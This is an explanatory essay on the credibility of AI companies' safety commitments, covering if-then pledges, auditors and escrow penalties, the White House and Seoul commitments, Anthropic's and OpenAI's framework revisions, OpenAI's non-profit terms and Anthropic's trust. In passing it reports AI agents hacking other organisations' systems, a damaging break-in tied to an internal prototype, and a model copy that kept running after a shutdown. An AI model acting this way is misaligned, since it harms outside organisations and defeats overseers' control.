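| Who checks | Nobody | An independent auditor with access to the logs and the staff, who publishes a verdict within 30 days of the tests |
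| What follows a breach | Nothing | The company withdraws the model until it has complied, and forfeits $200 million from an escrow account |

What the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls an if-then commitment names a situation and the precautions it would require. People can agree to one without agreeing on how likely the situation is, which helps in a field where experts disagree about nearly every risk. It also commits a company to act on what its tests find, whereas a company that has promised only to test its models can find something alarming, release the model anyway and still keep its promise.

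The deadline refers to use instead of release so that it also covers internal prototypes, like the one that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. The escrow account holds $200 million so that the company loses money on average by cheating if the chance of detection is above 20%, assuming that skipping the tests is worth $40 million, as in the earlier example.

Schelling argues that a commitment needs precise terms because, if someone has to use judgment to decide whether a breach has occurred, everyone involved may prefer to decide that it hasn't. He recalls that in 1950 the American agency in charge of the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not said how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything, and the threat was not very believable.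 A country's promise to increase exports "as much as possible" is similarly hard to check, as is a developer's promise to test "thoroughly".

A company can meet a precise commitment without serving its purpose, because people can often observe only a stand-in for what they care about. A firm, for example, pays its sales staff for sales and not for skill and effort. Two hundred hours of testing is a stand-in for competent testing, and a company could spend those hours on weak attempts that it expected to fail. It could also avoid the commitment by training a model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. The auditor therefore still needs some discretion to judge whether the tests were any good, which means that others have to trust the auditor. Publishing the logs would let everyone judge the tests, but criminals might also learn from them how to use the model for break-ins.

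### Checking before a breach and checking after it

In the table, the auditor's verdict can arrive after people have started using the model. By then the company may already have broken its promise, and the check can only reveal the breach and trigger the penalty. A breach would be much harder to commit if the auditor had to sign before anyone could use the model. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay about bargaining between future AI systems, similarly distinguishes an authority that verifies commitments in advance from one that punishes defectors afterwards. It also mentions the classic way of ruling out a breach, which comes from the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver doesn't have to guess whether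 he will.

In one of Schelling's less alarming examples, a bank fits its vault with a time lock so that the manager cannot open it early, even at gunpoint. In another, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless to both. An AI developer could similarly give an outside body one of the two digital keys needed to release a model. It could also use chips that will not run a model without approval, if engineers can perfect them.

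Checks after the fact are cheaper, because the company can keep working and the auditor can examine only a sample. But they depend on the deterrence condition, so they fail when the gain from cheating is too large, the chance of detection is too small or the company is too poor to pay. They are also poorly suited to irreversible harm, since a fine does not retrieve stolen files or a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. The size of the penalty matters much less when the check comes beforehand, but honest companies then have to wait along with dishonest ones. At Ball's rates of loss, a slow auditor could cost a developer more than most fines.

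Schelling also describes a way to combine the two. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each will be tempted to let the other pay first and then keep the money. If they divide the sum into many small contributions and take turns, neither risks more than one contribution. A developer can likewise release a model in stages, to a hundred users, then ten thousand, then everyone, with an auditor examining each stage before the next begins. The auditor's findings from the first stage can protect later users, though not the first hundred.

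This does not work for a model that can seriously harm outsiders before it has any users. The breach has to be stopped beforehand, and Patell and Guest explain why that is hard to guarantee. Developers cannot yet make models refuse dangerous requests reliably, and anyone who holds a copy of a model can cheaply train the refusals away. An outsider would therefore have to confirm that the approved model is harmless, that nobody has altered it since, and that the company is not running another model elsewhere. OpenAI itself missed a running copy when it shut down its research models in July.

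## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

AI companies have kept some of their voluntary safety promises, broken a few, and rewritten several of the most important ones. It is hard to be more exact, because few of the promises came with a deadline, a way to check them, or a penalty for breaking them.

A company can break a promise by acting against it while it is still in force, revise it quietly by changing the wording without drawing attention to what was dropped, or revise it openly by announcing the change and giving reasons. Companies usually reserve the right to revise their own safety policies, so they seldom need to break them.

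### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find flaws, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and pictures, publish what their models can and can't do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues.

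*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) to staff who need it. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, the researchers used only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of them scored every pair separately, and the whole team settled disagreements.

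| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 73–83% | OpenAI (83%), Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%) |
| 50–67% | Amazon and Meta (67%), IBM (53%), Nvidia and Salesforce (50%) |
| 37–43% | Cohere (43%), Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (37%) |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but 17% matches the individual companies' scores.) They also scored low on rewarding outsiders who report problems, averaging 34%, which is surprising because a company that offers rewards has good reason to advertise them.

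A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company had kept its promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences against theft secret. Some of the signatories hardly train models of their own, so they had few weights to protect.

A point for an indicator is also weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on the company's own account, so OpenAI's 83% is best read as a score for documentation. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling sound and pictures, many of them because they made no models that produce either. All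 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market the models, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

Wang and colleagues blame much of the uncertainty on the wording of the commitments. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the pairs, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. It is hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy", one of the 2023 promises. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company with only weaker models could have argued that it had no obligations. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend defining in future commitments what evidence would show that a company has met them, and suggest that companies report publicly on their progress after six months.

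The scores cover the period up to the end of 2024. Several of the highest-scoring companies have since rewritten their safety policies.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Also in July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

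The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

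If these accounts are right, OpenAI broke the promise. But the promise was hard to check, even though it included a number. OpenAI had not said whether the team would get its share evenly over the four years or mostly at the end, so it could claim to be on schedule with almost any amount until July 2027. It published no figures that would have shown whether it was keeping the promise. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, that fifth would be only 2% of the new total.

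### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

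Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with one in early 2026, so at least four of the Seoul signatories had missed the deadline by about a year. One was the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The French company Mistral also signed, and the institute is still urging it to publish a full framework. These are clear breaches, and the commitments included no penalty for them.

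The index is the closest thing to an update of Wang and colleagues' scores, although it measures something different. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 safety indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute's summary shows that OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition, while xAI and DeepSeek each fell from a D.

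A company can get a low grade without breaking a promise, as DeepSeek can, because it did not sign at Seoul and has no framework. The grades are also partly a matter of opinion. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards.

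The reviewers' most relevant finding on promises, which does not depend on the grades, was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached specified danger levels, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. This review is almost certainly the "third-party review" behind NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which came out on the same day as the Axios article. NPR wrote that the companies had "quietly" backed away from some safety protocols. The word "quietly" is unfair to Anthropic, which announced its largest change and published its reasons.

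All four companies had also signed the Seoul commitments. If a company removes the pledge from its own framework but remains a signatory to those commitments, its two public statements are hard to reconcile.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability level, Anthropic would have to apply stricter safeguards, and it would stop developing and releasing models if those safeguards weren't ready.

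Anthropic kept the first demanding part of this promise. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards it calls ASL-3, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet its own standard, it developed programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic (2026) says that its tests often could not show for certain whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that it applied the safeguards in those cases rather than wait for better tests.

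But that same month Anthropic changed a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. The standard had previously exempted only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic (2026) recorded the change in its public log as a "minor revision", but hardly anyone apart from specialists reads such logs, so this was close to a quiet revision.

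The rewrite of 24 February 2026, version 3.0, went much further.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the safeguards aren't ready | Anthropic would pause, unless a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent safeguards | No promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model | Anthropic would provide it at a later capability level | Anthropic recommends it for the whole industry |
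| A model that can do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic | Anthropic would make a case that it had dealt with the risks | No separate threshold |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Regular reports on the overall risk | None | Every three to six months |
| Public list of safety goals | None | A "roadmap" of goals that are not binding |

Anthropic gives three main reasons. Its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous, so crossing one did not produce the clear public warning it had hoped for. Governments acted on AI safety more slowly than it had expected. And some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide, for example the highest of the security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, which RAND itself considers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argues that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies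 would take the lead. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could have meant a very expensive pause.

They think this was better than keeping the promise and falling behind, or keeping it on paper and using the exception for competitors when the time came. Openly dropping the promise is more honest than the second option. Their first reaction was negative, and they still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that other companies will lower their standards without adding the new reports. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress, and must get outside review of the reports only in narrow circumstances.

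The argument about perverse incentives is weaker than it first appears. If a company is reluctant to declare its model dangerous because of the burden that would follow, one remedy is to reduce that burden. Another, which Anthropic did not choose, is to let someone else make the declaration.

The timing also counts against the revision. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model did not reach the junior-researcher threshold, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. The rewrite then removed the threshold, and an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic dropped it because it was a bad threshold or because it was about to become inconvenient. In Anthropic's favour, it also published a report on 10 February on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised a few months earlier. And it said before the rewrite that its judgments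 on the threshold had become more subjective than it would like.

People disagree about how much Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky (2026), who led the revision, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always change the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. In 2023 the exception applied only to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, extended it to any competitor that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the promise was unconditional. The text allowed the change, but people who had read about the promise without studying its footnotes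 had reason to feel misled.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who was one of the reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, overstates what Anthropic did when he says that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, but version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it did pause some training a few months later, after AI agents had hacked other organisations' systems. Version 3.0 had also removed the old policy's references to cyberattacks, but six weeks later Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it was too good at them. No clause required either decision, so outsiders cannot use them to predict what Anthropic will do next time.

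### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported a new provision that allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, ensure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

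One can reasonably defend such a clause on the grounds that if a rival has already released a model that helps people make weapons, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding a similar one. But every company can make this argument. Suppose four companies have the same clause and a fifth releases a dangerous model. The first of the four can then relax its safeguards a little, which gives the second a reason to relax its own, and so on. OpenAI's conditions would slow this down, since each company would have to keep stronger safeguards than the one before it, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met those conditions.

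Anthropic's old exception worked in much the same way. Both exceptions make the promises of competing companies hard to assess separately, because outsiders can check a promise that depends on rivals' conduct only if they can also see what the rivals are doing.

OpenAI openly announced the revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and listed it in a change log. It also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks, saying that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced, and recalled that the first version had a Critical level for models able to talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the new version was clearly better than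 the old one, especially on models that misbehave inside the company, but seemed to consider it a weak commitment because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

### The training pause of August 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains an unusually strict rule about cyberattacks. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide what the rule meant in practice.

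On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a larger interruption. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for its results. The largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it. Four days later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach the Critical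 level, the first of its models to do so, and that its safeguards were now good enough for release.

OpenAI did hold back a large training run, but it has not said that the framework required it to. It describes the two-week pause as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part, and says it used the time to isolate its research computers and extend its monitoring. The slowdown on Astra itself is more clearly connected to the framework.

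It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. It continued with smaller training runs after the two weeks, so it slowed development without halting it. OpenAI could reply that the rule applies only once a model has reached the Critical level, and that it did not conclude that this model had done so until September, when the safeguards were in place. That reading makes the rule much weaker, because a company could keep training a suspected Critical model until it finished assessing it. The framework does not specify which reading is correct, and OpenAI interprets the framework itself.

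The pause was expensive, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, and continuing as before would have put its reputation at risk and might have led to lawsuits. The pause is therefore some evidence of caution, but weaker evidence than if it had not followed such a failure.

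The public evidence for this comes mostly from OpenAI. The headline of Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, presents the pause as the company's claim. Outsiders can't be sure who inside OpenAI is responsible for applying the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

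### Why the rules have to change

The companies are right that a framework written in 2023 had to change. Anthropic says its models were essentially chatbots then, but by 2026 they could use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. Some early rules also proved impractical. Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late because its staff wanted to do them better. It had also promised a safety margin for models trained with up to six times as much computing power, but Anthropic could not reliably measure such a margin with its methods.

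These were small breaches, and outsiders know about them because Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic responded to tests that had overrun by only three days by extending the interval from three months to six. Rushed tests are a real problem, so the longer interval may have been sensible, but it also made the commitment easier to keep.

Revisions can also make a policy stricter, so banning them would prevent improvements. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in how the company is run, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation and models used only inside the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI began requiring monitoring of training runs that its earlier rules had left out.

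An outsider can learn something from a revision's direction and timing. A company that relaxes a rule years before it matters gives up little and may simply have learned something, but if it does so just as a model approaches the threshold, it has saved itself money and its explanation deserves more scrutiny. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026, reaching version 3.4, and most of the later changes were clarifications or additions. The footnote of May 2025 and the missing researcher threshold most need explaining, because both changes came when the old wording was about to burden the company.

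If competition is the main obstacle to keeping a promise, a company has a reason to want rules that bind its competitors too. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for such laws than it has, given its own argument. OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). The Future of Life Institute is sceptical of such statements and recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring their lobbying into line with their existing safety commitments.

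## Can a company bind its own future decisions?

Anthropic and OpenAI could rewrite their safety frameworks because they had kept the power to do so. A company that wants people to believe its promises can give some of that power to someone else, and the law offers several ways to do this. None makes a promise permanent, but they differ in who can force the company to comply and who must agree to any change in the terms.

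| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| A clause in the company's charter | Directors and larger stockholders | The board and a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires more |
| Control by a non-profit | The non-profit's board and the state attorney general | The non-profit's board, within the limits of charity law |
| Trustees who elect directors | The trustees, and anyone else the trust agreement names | Whoever the trust agreement names |
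| A contract | The other party | Both parties together |
| An undertaking to a regulator | The regulator, usually through a court | The company and the regulator together |
| A public statement that carries legal liability | Investors, customers or regulators | The company, but only for the future |

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose charters name a public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that purpose against stockholders' profits and the interests of people the company affects. But only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Someone harmed by a model has no such right if they own no shares.

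The public benefit form mainly permits directors to put the public benefit ahead of stockholders' financial interests, without requiring them to. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives the example of Elon Musk's offer for Twitter. It was so high that the directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could refuse such an offer or accept it. A company can also change its stated purpose. The programmer Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 charter gave its purpose as the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's "long term benefit". The new wording is probably no weaker, but it would be hard to prove that a company had violated either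 version.

The parties to a contract can agree to cancel it, as Schelling noted about his house buyer's bet. They can also change its terms, as OpenAI and Microsoft did in October 2025. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, according to Fortune (2025).

### OpenAI's non-profit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a business under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit.

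OpenAI later planned a restructuring that would have stopped its non-profit from overseeing the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, could intervene because state law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the non-profit would stay in charge. In a letter to Bonta that month, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI still accused the charities and labour leaders who had opposed the restructuring of "serious misconceptions".

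In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation and abolished the profit cap it had promised the public in 2019. The non-profit received about a quarter of the new company's shares. It also kept control of the business, as OpenAI had promised in 2019 and the attorneys general had insisted.

### The terms of October 2025

The Delaware and California terms overlap heavily. Delaware's are conditions of Jennings's decision not to object to the restructuring, while California's are in a signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

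| Term | Who can use or enforce it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The non-profit appoints and removes the company's directors | The non-profit's board; the attorneys general | In California's version it lasts only while the non-profit keeps a special class of shares, which its board may give up |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not profit | The non-profit; the attorneys general | Someone has to decide which questions are about safety |
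| The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee | It doesn't have to |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the non-profit agrees to a change of control or mission | California | No veto |
| Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors must not sit on the company's board | The attorneys general | All the others can sit on both |
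| OpenAI will continue to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers | California | Almost any measure would do |

If California thinks OpenAI has broken the agreement, it can go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no fines, so a judge would have to decide on a remedy. It applies only to OpenAI and the state, which leaves users, employees and rivals with no obvious way to sue under it. Bonta's office can use the 21 days to have experts study a proposed change at the non-profit's expense, and it has kept its ordinary power to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. In Delaware, Jennings would have to rely on that kind of power, since the terms she announced include no procedure for disputes.

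The safety committee's power to halt a release is the most direct check, but the committee can use it only if it knows something is wrong. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as the directors. That access doesn't cover warnings that executives keep to themselves, and the two employees who complained about monitoring before the Hugging Face incident wrote to executives.

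In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which had campaigned against the plan, counts 20 concessions and calls the result a substantial improvement, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. Weissman, a harsher critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business.

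### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early donor, tried to enforce its original mission by suing the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. He accused them of abandoning the mission and claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, a jury in Oakland unanimously found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury was only advisory, according to the German broadcaster DW, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Rogers thought an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact, and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune.

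OpenAI won, but neither the jury nor the judge decided whether it had broken its founding promises, or whether a donor who sued in time could have enforced them. The right to sue over a breach may expire after three years, even if the promise was made to humanity and runs for decades.

### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic, which has no non-profit above it, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose five trustees elect four of the company's seven directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Anthropic designed the trust's power over the board to grow in stages, as time passed and the company raised money. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public, that the trust can generally elect and remove these four directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really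 control Claude*, points to another passage of the filing, which gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. A trustee who objects to a model's release can therefore advise against it, or help to replace directors and hope that the new ones stop it.

The trust's strength also depends on who can abolish it. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe for an untried arrangement, which is reasonable, but it did not publish the trust agreement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) looked for the override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the agreement instead. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important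 decisions but its terms were still secret on 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed the S-1.

Since Anthropic's public offering, its seven co-founders have jointly held one special share with 50.1% of the vote on most questions that go to stockholders, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days. Until then, ordinary investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, as Anthropic told them in the filing.

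This protects the trust from impatient investors, but not necessarily from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees are to receive their own class of voting stock, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust is supposed to check can overrule it by agreeing among themselves. Some employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and would presumably resist overruling the trust. But many also own shares that would lose value if the company held back a model.

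A vacancy can also weaken the trust. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four board seats was empty. According to loops, that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie between the two groups in his side's favor.

Outsiders also have to judge the trustees. Lichtenberg lists the four in office in October: the head of a health charity, the head of a national-security think tank, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

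### Five days in November 2023

Supporters of independent boards argue that outsiders needn't trust a chief executive whom the board can dismiss. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's non-profit board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They clearly had the legal power to do so, but they gave the public, the staff and Microsoft almost no further explanation.

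Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have put that deal in danger. Within five days the board agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left.

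The board did try something like imposing the non-profit's values, so Weissman's charge that this never happened isn't quite fair, but he is right that the non-profit's control was much weaker in practice than on paper. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his replacement. Their only remaining threat was to let OpenAI collapse, and the staff and investors either didn't believe the board would do this or didn't think it should.

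The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop an unsafe project. WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate, concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and had removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because it was worried about product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, the distinction between trust and safety is rather artificial, because directors cannot supervise safety if they cannot believe what the chief executive tells them.

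Governance structure still has some value. For years, the main power OpenAI's board had was to fire the chief executive, and firing a popular one is about the most disruptive thing a board can do. Delaying one release for a month is a much smaller step, and few employees would resign over it. The safety committee's right to delay releases, backed by two attorneys general, is therefore easier to use than the right to fire Altman was. But committee members still have to be willing to use it. Most of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 lost their seats, even though the board's rules had not changed.

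### When a false statement is expensive

Investors can hold a company liable for false statements even if none of its directors has the courage to act. The strictest rule in American securities law is Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets people who bought shares in a public offering recover their losses if the registration statement, such as Anthropic's S-1, contained a false or misleading statement that would have mattered to investors. They don't have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 in Anthropic's offering. The law caps recovery at the offering price, so claims over those shares could not exceed about $81 billion. If the discovery of a falsehood took the price from $83 to $78, the buyers could claim at most $4.9 billion.

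Statements outside the registration statement, such as those in a system card or blog post, fall under Rule 10b-5 instead. Under this rule, investors must prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this caused their loss. The rule covers both private and listed companies.

Investors have won large settlements over a company's safety claims before. In 2010 an explosion killed 29 men at a coal mine owned by Massey Energy, and investors sued, claiming that Massey had misled them about its safety record. The company that had since bought Massey settled for $265 million. The money went to stockholders, because securities law protects people who lose money on shares. That law helps a third party like Hugging Face only if the fear of such a suit makes the developer more careful.

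Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something relevant to their choices, even if the company didn't intend to mislead them. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence, but it can obtain an order that is expensive to violate. Facebook accepted one in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Companies also face risks under state law. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit over Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories, although they appeared in press releases and letters rather than ordinary advertisements. Nike settled for $1.5 million. California voters have since restricted such suits to people who have lost money or property.

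A developer can avoid much of this legal risk by keeping its statements vague. If it announces that outside experts tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons before release, and no experts did, the statement is false, and investors or customers who relied on it may have a case. If it announces only that it is "deeply committed to safety", courts will usually dismiss this as puffery, which is talk too vague for a sensible person to rely on. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as ABC News notes.

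Under *Omnicare* (2015), a Supreme Court case about a registration statement, a company that says "we believe our safeguards are adequate" can be liable if it doesn't believe this, or if the statement is misleading because it omits facts about the basis for that opinion. A developer that said this without having tested its safeguards could therefore be liable.

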